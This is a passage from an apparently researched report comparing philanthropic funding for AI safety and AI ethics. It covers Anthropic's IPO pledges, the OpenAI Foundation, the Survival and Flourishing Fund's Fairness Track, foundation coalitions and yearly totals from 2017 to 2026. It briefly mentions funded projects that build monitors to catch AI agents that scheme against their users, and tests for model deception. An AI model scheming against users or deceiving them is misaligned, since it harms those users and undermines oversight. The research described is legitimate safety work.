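The foundation's "AI resilience" programme, led by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, is its closest area to AI safety. The programme covers the safety of AI models as well as defences against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation's other areas are life sciences, the economic effects of AI and support for communities. The foundation planned to give away $1 billion in 2026 and had announced about $130 million in grants by August. The $250 million in the table is a quarter of the year's plan, and AI safety in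 the narrower sense could receive much less.

OpenAI the company makes its own, smaller gifts. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a global fund for research outside the leading companies.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a record value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). This implies that they own about $140 billion of shares, or 9 percent of the company. The amount charities receive will depend on the share price when the founders give.

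Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees also plan to give. Olson reported that about half take part in the company's donation-matching scheme. Early employees had the best terms, with Anthropic giving three dollars for each dollar of their own, so a donation of $1 million in shares could direct $4 million to charity. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown prospective investors the cost of its charitable programme as an expense. Anthropic pays in new shares instead of cash, so the other shareholders bear the cost through slightly smaller stakes in the company.

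Employees can put their gifts into donor-advised funds, and Anthropic works with providers of these funds, such as Daffy. The donor can't take the money back, but US law sets no date by which it must leave the account. An employee could therefore make a large gift in 2027 and not recommend a grant to a safety group until years later. Many employees also can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The listing therefore contributed little directly to the growth in safety funding in 2026, though Coefficient and other funders were already planning for the money.

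In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the listing price. The board can add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the value rose to $2.25 trillion, the fund could own 7 percent, or about $158 billion, more than double the value of its initial holding.

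The fund may do little for AI safety. Anthropic keeps its safety research in-house because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. The company suggested that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and gave help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts as its main example.

Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested in Anthropic early, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. Pollard attributes this to a spokesperson's statement to The New York Times, which did not name the nonprofit. Critics see other conflicts of interest when money from AI companies pays for research on those companies' products.

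### Berger's $40 billion and AI safety's part of it

Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The projection covers giving to all causes, not just AI safety. It is based on a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending 10 percent of that each year would come to $37 billion, which Berger rounded up.

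Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). Another $40 billion would add 6 or 7 percent, which fits Berger's remark that the new money would be less than a tenth of the total.

The assumption that donors will spend 10 percent a year is probably the weakest. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion in 2026, which is less than 1 percent of its stake. If all the new donors spent 3 percent a year, they would give about $11 billion annually from the same $370 billion. But the historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that donors with AI fortunes may feel more urgency than earlier industrialists did, because they expect AI to bring both great danger and great benefits.

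Nobody has published an estimate of how much will go to AI safety, but the first commitments show that a lot will go elsewhere. Coefficient and Good Ventures have promised $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion for an expanded programme against malaria. Coefficient has promised to spend the proceeds of some AI investments on mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). At least one Anthropic co-founder planned to give to Trump Accounts, a US government savings programme for children. Charities that give cash to poor households or study the welfare of wild animals are preparing for new donors too.

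AI safety received about 12 percent of Coefficient's grants up to 2023 and roughly 40 percent in 2025. The same shares of $40 billion would be $4.8 billion and $16 billion a year. But Coefficient's donors chose AI safety years before most people had heard of it, and there is no reason to assume that thousands of Anthropic employees will share their priorities. Even 1 percent of the $40 billion would be $400 million a year, as much as Coefficient gave to the field in 2025.

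The field might struggle to spend the larger sums. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world worked as AI safety grantmakers. If they distributed the $1.77 billion in the table, each would handle $30 million to $59 million a year on average. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to reach anyone because there are so few grantmakers. The guide is partly a recruitment pitch, and it discloses that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder. But the concern extends beyond organisations that Coefficient pays. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* says new charitable money of every kind is likely to arrive faster than anyone can absorb it.

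Funders have responded by looking for people who can use large sums. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to start ambitious organisations to work on safety problems that nobody had taken on. A $160 million grant like Resolution's also saves grantmakers' time, because they make one decision instead of a hundred decisions on grants of $1.6 million, but a single mistake wastes more money.

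AI safety funding also depends on share prices. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much investors think those companies are worth. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. The Anthropic founders' pledge would fall from $112 billion to about $22 billion. Chen, who co-founded the grants platform Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth in AI, so the field's earlier donors might have to cut back at the same time as the new ones.

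One commenter on Chen's questions put the chance of such a crash at 10 percent or somewhat more. Another suggested that safety money might matter less afterwards, presumably because a crash would mean AI was advancing more slowly. Even so, a research group that had hired people expecting money from a donor's shares would have to find other funding or let them go.

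## Funders who pay for both ethics and safety work

Since 2023, several funders have paid for both AI ethics and AI safety work. Jaan Tallinn, one of the first donors to AI safety, has set aside part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's budget for fairness. The Packard Foundation, a member of the Humanity AI coalition, has paid for meetings on AI safety. These grants are mostly small compared with what the same donors spend in the field they know best.

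### What both fields ask for

The main argument for funding both is that people in the two fields often want the same rules, even when they disagree about which harms matter most. Both groups ask for outside audits of AI systems, more disclosure by developers, legal liability for harm, and limits on the power of a few companies.

Audits are the clearest case of work that serves both ethics and safety. An auditor needs access to a model to measure how often it rejects qualified applicants from a minority, and to find out whether it would help someone make a weapon. Companies don't want to hand over a valuable model, and the auditor may not want to hand over the test, because the company could train the model to pass it. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, can run the test without revealing either side's secrets to the other. In June 2025 Good Ventures recorded a $10.9 million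 grant to the nonprofit OpenMined for enclaves to evaluate language models. The foundation files the grant under risks from advanced AI, but a civil rights group could use the same technology.

Ethics and safety projects can save a lot of money by sharing secure access. Suppose the access costs $10 million to build and each field's tests cost another $1 million. Two separate projects would cost $22 million, while a joint one would cost $12 million. The saving shrinks if the fields need different things. For example, an auditor testing a hiring program for bias also needs records of the people it turned down, which are no help in a test of weapons knowledge.

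Funding for disclosure can also serve both ethics and safety. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices, and in December 2025 it reported that five leading companies had answered its survey for the first time. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, granted $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard of AI test results. The coalition's data standard lets people compare those results across models and laboratories. A standard like this can hold scores for both bias and dangerous abilities.

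The fields have less in common on liability. A developer who must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, whether it is a wrongful arrest or a cyberattack, and people who represent someone already harmed need a court that can award compensation. But no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue, so people who worry mainly about extreme risks have more reason to want controls before a model's release.

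Funders on both sides also worry about concentrated power. In its guidance for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that AI could concentrate wealth and power, "benefitting only a privileged few". MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, wrote that AI systems already "disrupt livelihoods and concentrate power", and that foundations have to work together because none could meet the challenge alone. Funders who share this worry may still disagree about what to do. For example, requiring a licence for the most powerful models might prevent accidents but could also protect the few companies rich enough to comply.

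A donor who wants each extra dollar to do the most good has another reason to fund both. If returns diminish, the first $200,000 for a neglected ethics laboratory may do more good than the last $200,000 for a well-funded safety group. That justifies some ethics grants even for a donor who thinks safety is the bigger problem, but it isn't an argument for an equal split.

### Tallinn's Fairness Track

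A funder may be described as funding both ethics and safety work if it makes separate grants to groups in each field, supports one organisation that does both, or joins a coalition with funders from the other field. Separate grants are the best evidence that a funder has put its own money into both fields, and they let researchers estimate what share of its giving goes to each.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced its Fairness Track in 2024. Three of that year's 12 recommenders judged applications for the Fairness Track, three for a parallel Freedom Track and six for the main track. The fund says the Fairness Track's purpose is to use AI to "empower the disempowered", which covers more than research on biased or unaccountable systems. A group that brings AI tools to poor communities could also qualify.

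According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the fairness recommenders directed $2.26 million of that round's $19.01 million, or 12 percent. Several of their choices were university researchers with few ties to AI safety. They recommended $365,000 for Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies inequality, $326,000 for Brown University's AI Governance Lab, and $163,000 for a University of Rhode Island laboratory that studies machine learning in social settings. Together these three received $854,000, or 4.5 percent of the round.

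The track became less important the next year, although the fund had more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million, of which the fairness recommenders directed only $1.8 million, or 5 percent. The fund had expected this track and the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million each, but the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $14 million.

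Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell received $170,000 in 2025, all of it from the Fairness Track. The track's largest recommendation was $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and it also gave $170,000 to FAR.AI. Both organizations also received money from other parts of the round. Both have close ties to AI safety, so a grant from the Fairness Track was not always for AI ethics.

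The fund's own figures support very different estimates for 2025:

- Wang's laboratory, the clearest example of AI ethics among the recipients, received 0.5 percent of the money.
- The fairness recommenders directed 5 percent.
- Applicants who had flagged their proposals for the Fairness Track received $14.3 million, or 42 percent.

The last figure surely overstates ethics funding, because applicants could flag a proposal for either special track or both, and had a strong incentive to seek the extra attention. The first may be too low, because a few other recipients, such as the AI & Democracy Foundation ($195,000), work on questions that concern both fields. The true share is probably between 0.5 and 5 percent. These are shares of the whole round, which also funded work on biosecurity and other causes, so the shares of its AI money alone would be slightly higher.

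Even so, the track probably changed who received money. Pierson, Wang and the Brown and Rhode Island laboratories got nothing from recommenders on the other tracks. The fund's method lets one enthusiastic recommender get a project funded, so the choice of recommenders matters. The fairness recommenders in 2025 were the policy researcher Irene Solaiman and two academics, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later published the study that found ethics and safety papers seldom refer to each other. The fund again planned $2 million to $4 million for the track in 2026, out of $20 million to $40 million for all its rounds.

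### Foundations that crossed in the other direction

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation has made the clearest safety grants of any Humanity AI member. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from different countries work on reducing AI's risks. Packard paid the second grant from its programme on democracy, rights and governance, so it evidently saw a connection between AI safety and its older causes. The 2026 grant equals 1.5 percent of the $10 million a year Packard would pay if Humanity AI's members contributed equally.

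MacArthur is harder to classify. The foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* says the programme also funds work on AI, national security and geopolitics. Of the foundation's $10 million in grants aligned with Humanity AI, $2 million was for AI Now's work on national security and $1 million was for New America, a Washington think tank, partly for a series of international dialogues on AI. These grants cover some of the same subjects as CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funded. About 30 percent of the $10 million could therefore count as safety funding if the grants are classified by subject, but none of it does if they are classified by recipient, because AI Now's work on military AI comes from the same concern with accountability as the rest of its research.

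The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which was built on a technology publisher's fortune, pays for both kinds of work but specialises in neither. Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* lists its grants for 2025, when it spent $75.8 million on 149 of them. Five were clearly for rights and accountability:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | $750,000 | Work on automated government decisions and a global AI campaign |
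| ACLU Foundation | $500,000 | AI policy and tests for online discrimination |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | $500,000 | Its AI Governance Lab |
| Brookings Institution | $350,000 | Its AI Equity Lab |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | $300,000 | Fair and accountable AI policies |

These grants total $2.4 million, or about 3 percent of the year's spending. The clearest safety grant was $400,000, or 0.5 percent, to the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, for work on the risks of language models. Counting borderline grants, such as $250,000 for the Munich Security Conference to study security risks from AI, would raise these shares a little.

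Most of the McGovern Foundation's money helps people use AI. For example, it gave $900,000 for forecasts of renewable energy in India and $600,000 for maternal health tools in Africa. Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* describes the grants as an effort to shape how people use the technology and who gets to use it. So although the foundation funds both ethics and safety work, it isn't an example of a large funder that bridges the two fields. Lucy Bernholz, who directs Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, has criticised foundations in general for putting AI adoption ahead of safety testing.

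Schmidt Sciences funds safety work but does not count as an ethics funder. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* describes research on how to oversee systems with superhuman abilities and how to control risks from many interacting AI systems. The featured projects include tests for deception and ways to detect whether a model has already seen the questions in a test. Better tests could also help ethics researchers, but only as a side benefit. Eric Schmidt's philanthropy helped pay for ethics teaching between 2018 and 2020. More recently, Schmidt Sciences has supported the humanities through projects such as an AI study of paintings with the Louvre, which uses AI but does not examine its harms.

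The table compares the funders that have published enough to calculate a share.

| Funder | Total | Money that crosses the divide | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $19.01 million | $854,000 to $2.26 million | 4.5–12% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.33 million | $170,000 to $1.8 million | 0.5–5% |
| MacArthur Foundation, aligned grants | $10 million | none to $3 million | 0–30% |
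| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, 2025 | $75.8 million | $400,000 for safety, the smaller side | 0.5% |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety grants in 2025 | about $400 million | none to $10.9 million | 0–2.7% |

The upper figure for Coefficient is the OpenMined grant, which Good Ventures paid. Coefficient recommended the grant as safety work, so it also counts as ethics funding only if it is enough that both fields can use the tool.

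### Organisations with funders from both sides

EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, has received grants from both Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, which co-chairs Humanity AI. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), EleutherAI grew out of an online group of researchers who objected when OpenAI released GPT-3 without the source code. They built an open alternative, and the group became a nonprofit in early 2023. It now studies how AI systems make decisions, maintains training data that other researchers use, and works on policy for safety and transparency.

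A single piece of this work can serve both fields. If outsiders can inspect a model, one researcher can trace why it gives worse answers about some groups of people, and another can look for signs that it conceals information. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, cited both a model's capabilities and its biases as reasons the developer should not control who studies it.

The Chronicle doesn't give the size of either grant. EleutherAI's annual budget was below $3 million, so even if Omidyar Network had paid for a full year, it would have spent less than a tenth of its $30 million AI fund. Mike Kubzansky, Omidyar Network's chief executive at the time, wanted philanthropy to pay for the "seat belts and catalytic converters" of AI, including systems for auditing models, a description that covers much of what both fields do.

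The Institute for Security and Technology also receives money from both ethics and safety funders. Its *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST’s AI Risk Reduction* (2025) reports that the foundation had supported its work on advanced models for two years. The institute studied how the risks change with the degree of access a developer allows, from a closed model to one that anyone can download. It also examined malicious use, and planned to study what happens when people no longer take part in an AI system's decisions. On the safety side, Longview Philanthropy supports a separate research project on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, according to the institute's *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024).

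Two such funders can support the same organisation without either having changed its priorities. Longview can pay for the nuclear project and McGovern for the work on models without either supporting the other's cause. The overlap is closer at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, because Tallinn's fund and Packard both supported the same core activity. Tallinn's fund recommended $580,000 for the forum in 2024, a year before Packard's first grant.

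### Coalitions across the divide

Packard and McGovern also joined Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences in the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The other backers were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, a later group of 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 applications, shared more than $5 million. One project builds monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. Others test whether AI could help with biological or cyber attacks.

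This coalition pooled money from ethics and safety donors but spent it on safety. The announcement doesn't break down the $10 million by donor, so Packard's and McGovern's shares are unknown. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the four companies founded, took over the fund's management in 2025 after the nonprofit that had run it announced it was closing. Foundations that want research independent of AI companies would have to consider whether this fund can provide it.

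The Pro-Human AI Coalition brings together a wider range of groups but is not mainly a source of grants. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced it on 15 September 2026. The coalition's co-founders include Anthony Aguirre, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data. The coalition lists both Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute on its steering committee, along with Project Liberty, the Montreal research institute Mila and the nonprofit Ergo Impact.

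The alliance followed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute helped coordinate in March. The declaration has 34 principles under five themes, including corporate accountability and avoiding concentrated power, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Its signatories range from Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligence, to the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, one of McGovern's grantees, signed the declaration and joined the coalition.

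The coalition plans to coordinate policy, run campaigns, design AI systems and work with countries other than the United States and China. Members can do all this without changing how they spend their grant budgets. So the coalition is good evidence that funders from both fields can agree on political aims, but not yet that either side is paying for the other's research.

### Reasons to refuse the other side's money

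Refusals are much harder to document than joint funding. No prominent ethics group seems to have publicly turned down a grant because it came from an AI safety donor, and no prominent safety group seems to have refused money from Ford or MacArthur. A group may decline quietly or never apply, and neither decision would appear in a list of grants.

EleutherAI did refuse a much larger sum, but from a venture capitalist, who promised to raise $100 million, over 30 times the laboratory's annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status. Biderman declined because she wanted experts who had no "vested financial interest" in the technology's commercial success. The same reasoning could lead a group to refuse a philanthropist with shares in an AI company. Data & Society's gift policy already allows such refusals.

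A rule against taking money from investors in AI companies would, if applied consistently, exclude funders of both ethics and safety work. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic, but Omidyar Network also took a stake in the company in 2024, with the stated aim of upholding its ethical commitments. An ethics group that followed the rule might therefore have to refuse Omidyar Network, one of its own field's oldest funders.

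A group might also refuse a grant because accepting it would improve the donor's reputation. If a respected civil rights organisation took Tallinn's money, he could point to the grant as a sign that its members shared his concern about extinction. Hoffman had the opposite objection to the OpenAI grant, that the funder was improving the recipient's reputation. The risk is greater if the donor asks for publicity or chooses the research topic, and smaller with general support, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Wang's laboratory.

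The practical reply is that if Wang had declined the $170,000, the fund could have given it to another applicant, most likely one in AI safety. A second funder can also make a group less dependent on the first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to reduce this dependence with matching pledges, which it pays out only when a group raises money elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, must raise about $2.8 million from other donors to collect the full $696,000 pledged to it.

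This protection depends on the size of the second grant. For a group that spends $3 million a year and gets most of it from one foundation, a second grant of $170,000 would cover about three weeks of spending.

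## How the sums compare

AI ethics and AI safety received similar sums in 2017, unless Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI counts as safety funding, in which case safety received much more. The comparison for 2023 depends mainly on how many years of grants the ethics foundations included in their $200 million. By 2025 AI safety was receiving at least four times as much as AI ethics.

### One rule for both fields

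The figures below count a grant in the year the funder commits it to a recipient. If a funder has only made a pledge, an equal share counts toward each year the pledge covers. Investments in companies don't count, and money that passes through an intermediary counts only once.

This rule makes a year with many long grants look better for recipients than it was. In 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The rule counts all $68 million in 2026, but Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the total and probably the first year's instalment.

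| Year and field | Low figure ($ million) | High figure ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, ethics | 7.6 from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative + 3.0 in direct grants = 10.6 | 27 pledged to the Initiative ÷ 3 years + 3.0 = 12 |
| 2017, safety | 9 | 9 + 30 for OpenAI = 39 |
| 2023, ethics | 200 ÷ 5 years = 40 | 200 ÷ 2 years + 30 from Knight = 130 |
| 2023, safety | 46 + 30 + 4 from the three main funds = 80 | 80 + 20 from funds backed by AI companies = 100 |
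| 2025, ethics | 11.6 from MacArthur + 2.4 from McGovern = 14 | 500 ÷ 5 years = 100 |
| 2025, safety | 351 from Coefficient + 135 from four others = 486 | 400 + 135 + 19 from smaller funds = 554 |
| 2026, ethics | 8 in pooled grants + 10 for the open call = 18 | 500 ÷ 5 years = 100 |
| 2026, safety | 1,000 from Coefficient + 177 from Longview + 20 from Tallinn's fund = 1,197 | 1,770, from funders' plans and forecasts |

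The ethics figures for 2025 and 2026 are certainly too low, because they include only money that outsiders can trace. Most of the 2026 safety figure is a forecast.

### 2017

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement, estimated that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. 80,000 Hours later used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on it in 2019. *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

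These are estimates of spending, so they can be much lower than the grants committed in the same year. The 2019 estimate is smaller than the $55 million that Open Philanthropy committed to CSET, the Georgetown think tank, in January 2019. The 2017 estimate can't include even one year of the OpenAI grant, which was worth $10 million a year.

On the ethics side, the Initiative's first grants came to $7.6 million. Luminate, MacArthur and Ford also gave Upturn and AI Now about $3 million directly that year, bringing the total to about $11 million. Averaging the Initiative's $27 million in pledges over the three years when it made most of its grants raises that total to about $12 million.

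Ethics was ahead by $2 million or $3 million without the OpenAI grant, a gap that a few unrecorded grants could close, but safety was far ahead with it. Including the grant makes sense when measuring how much safety donors were willing to spend, but not when measuring how much safety researchers had to work with. They had far less than $39 million, because OpenAI mostly worked on making AI more capable.

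### 2023

People estimating safety funding for these years usually add up the AI safety grants that the main funders publish, remove transfers between funds and add large one-off gifts. This method gives 2023 totals of about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year, so the true total may be slightly below $80 million.

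The method misses many small donors and most academic grants. It also makes the yearly totals swing widely, because it counts a five-year grant entirely in its first year. The AI Safety Fund and a grant programme at OpenAI, both backed by AI companies, would together add about $20 million. The year before, FTX's Future Fund had promised the field about $32 million, but some of it never arrived.

Ethics funding is harder to estimate. The ten foundations in the 2023 coalition did not say how many years their $200 million covered. If each spent about as much as MacArthur, a little over $5 million a year, the coalition would have spent roughly $50 million a year, and the $200 million would have lasted about four years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Knight Foundation, which was not in the coalition, would spend $30 million on a new institute for ethical technology at Georgetown.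 Adding that to the $50 million gives $80 million, the same as the low figure for safety.

The two fields therefore had about equal funding if the $200 million covered four years and Knight's whole gift counts. Ethics had more if the money covered less time. But the coalition's total also covered work outside AI ethics, and Knight's institute was not only for AI. If only research and advocacy on harms from AI systems count, safety probably had more.

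The Chronicle wrote in July 2023 that donors had committed "hundreds of millions" to ethical AI. That figure doesn't settle how the sums compare, because the article grouped ethical AI with "technology for good" and gave no yearly total.

### 2025 and 2026

Humanity AI's $500 million pledge sounds larger than the roughly $400 million that Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. Comparing them takes a few steps:

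1. The pledge covers five years, so it averages $100 million a year across the ten foundations.
2. Some of that money will go to education and the arts. Humanity AI has not published a breakdown by subject. If the members divided the money equally among the coalition's five areas, and only democracy and security counted as AI ethics, the field would receive $40 million a year.
3. Coefficient's public grant lists for 2025 add up to about $400 million. Its own figure is $351 million, for technical safety, security and training people for the field.
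4. Coefficient therefore gave 3.5 to 4 times the coalition's yearly average, and about 9 to 10 times the $40 million.

Safety still receives more money under a narrower definition. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that technical safety research alone received $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is more than 1.5 times Humanity AI's yearly average for all its subjects.

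For ethics funding to match safety funding in 2025, ethics funders outside Humanity AI would have needed to give almost $400 million. That is nearly twice the sum the 2023 coalition reported, which covered an unknown number of years, and it is very unlikely that so much money went unnoticed. The European AI & Society Fund supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows with money from 17 partners, according to its *Annual report 2025*. If each organisation received $250,000, those grants would total $15 million.

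The gap grew in 2026. Coefficient wrote in September that it was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety that year. In August it committed $352 million, 70 percent of what Humanity AI had promised to give over five years.

Some of Coefficient's 2026 AI safety commitments are multi-year grants like Epoch's, so it will pay part of the money in later years. This helps explain how those commitments fit with its large commitments to global health. Even if it spread the whole $1 billion equally over three years, it would still give $333 million a year to AI safety, more than three times Humanity AI's average.

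### Typical grants

DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, started with $3.7 million from several foundations. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in 2025 alone, about eight times as much, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years, about 19 times DAIR's starting funds.

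Later grants to ethics groups have also been fairly small. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records a 2025 grant to DAIR of $800,000 for 22 months, or about $436,000 a year. The foundation also gave the Partnership on AI $750,000 for just over three years, or about $237,000 a year.

But most safety grants are much smaller than Redwood's. Up to 2023, the median grants at the three main safety funds ranged from $25,000 to $257,000, below the $500,000 that most recipients of Humanity AI's first pooled grants received. Coefficient's technical safety grants in 2025 averaged less than $800,000.

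The largest grants account for much of the difference between the fields. Coefficient made most of its grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, in 2026. It gave the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman an initial $10 million to help set up an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. That grant equals the entire budget of Humanity AI's open call. Gifts on this scale are rare in AI ethics, though Knight's $30 million for Georgetown is an exception.

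Larger grants don't pay for proportionally more researchers. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for more computing power and for salaries that compete with those at AI companies. Suppose a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing, and an ethics researcher costs $150,000. Then $10 million would pay for 20 safety researchers or 66 ethics researchers for a year, and safety research with four times the funding of ethics research would employ only about 20% more people.

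### Weiss-Blatt's total for extinction risk

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology scholar and critic of the AI safety field, produced the best-known tally of its money. In October 2026 she put the money behind the extinction risk field at $2.879 billion. Her total combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving, so it is not directly comparable with one year's grants to AI ethics.

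Weiss-Blatt's earlier totals show how much a single entry can matter. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small group of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. In a post on X, she explained that two summaries of $500 million and $883 million had left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Adding that amount raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

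Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency, recorded at $665 million, makes up 57 percent of the smaller total and 43 percent of the larger one. The institute used some of the gift for a $25 million grant programme, so including both the gift and those grants in a total would count $25 million twice.

A rough total without the gift is $486 million, close to her lower starting figure. Up to 2023, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $53 million, FTX's fund had promised $32 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund had given $10 million. Musk's 2015 donation, the two cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute's grant programme add $55 million.

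Grants from 2024 and 2025 bring the total to about $1.2 billion. Reaching $2.879 billion would take another $1.7 billion, nearly as much as the high forecast for all of 2026. Adding Buterin's gift would still leave a gap of about $1 billion. Weiss-Blatt's figure is more than twice what donors had committed in grants by the end of 2025, though it may be a fair estimate of everything they have given or plan to give.

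Other critics have published even larger totals. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, tallied $5.9 billion in spending by a network of donors around Coefficient and another $37.8 billion in pledges, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Coefficient had given about $7 billion to all its causes by September 2026, according to Smith, and much of that went to global health and farm animals. The $5.9 billion therefore almost certainly includes a lot of money that had nothing to do with AI safety.

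### The missing tally for AI ethics

Nobody seems to have compiled a similar total for AI ethics, though Candid, a nonprofit that runs a large database of US foundation grants, has much of the necessary data. Safety grants are easier to count because a few funders make most of them and label them clearly. Manifund's *Trace* gathers them from public sources into one database.

Herzog, Naik and Khan (2021) came closest to counting AI philanthropy as a whole in *AIMS Philanthropy Project*. They looked for gifts related to AI, machine learning and data science, and their results show why searching for keywords would not be enough. At Open Philanthropy they found $128 million in the programme on AI risk and another $39 million elsewhere, including grants on land use and animal welfare. At the Rockefeller Foundation, the keyword search nearly tripled the total, from about $20 million to $56 million.

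They also searched news articles and found $2.22 billion from 47 donors. That sum includes $300 million from the Knight Foundation, 14 percent of the total, which was for local journalism rather than AI research. A search can also miss relevant grants. Ford's 2013 grant to Upturn, for example, was for civil rights groups, data and privacy, and its description might never mention AI. To count ethics funding properly, someone would have to read thousands of grant descriptions and decide which ones qualify.

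Lists of "AI ethics" money can also include safety grants. *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026) includes Humanity AI's $500 million alongside $40 million from Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research and $18 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Adding these would combine a five-year pledge with much shorter programmes and count safety money as ethics funding.

This gap in the records makes the ethics totals more likely than the safety totals to be too low. Correcting them could change the result for 2017 or 2023, when the two fields' totals were close, but probably not for 2025.

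### Universities, governments and companies

Grant totals leave out much of the money that pays for research. A professor who studies algorithmic bias on a university salary may never need a foundation grant. University salaries probably help ethics research more than safety research, since law, philosophy and social science departments already employed people who could take up the subject. The amount is almost impossible to estimate because so many researchers split their time between AI and other topics.

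Donors have also given universities and institutes large sums for computing in general. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists $350 million from the financier Stephen Schwarzman for a college of computing at MIT, and $125 million from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen for the Allen Institute for AI. Most of this money paid for building and using AI. But if 5 percent of Schwarzman's gift went to ethics, that would be $17.5 million, more than either estimate of the field's grants in 2017.

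The NSF ran one programme with a private partner in each field:

| Programme | Private partner | NSF's share | Partner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI, from 2019, over three years | Amazon | up to $10 million | up to $10 million |
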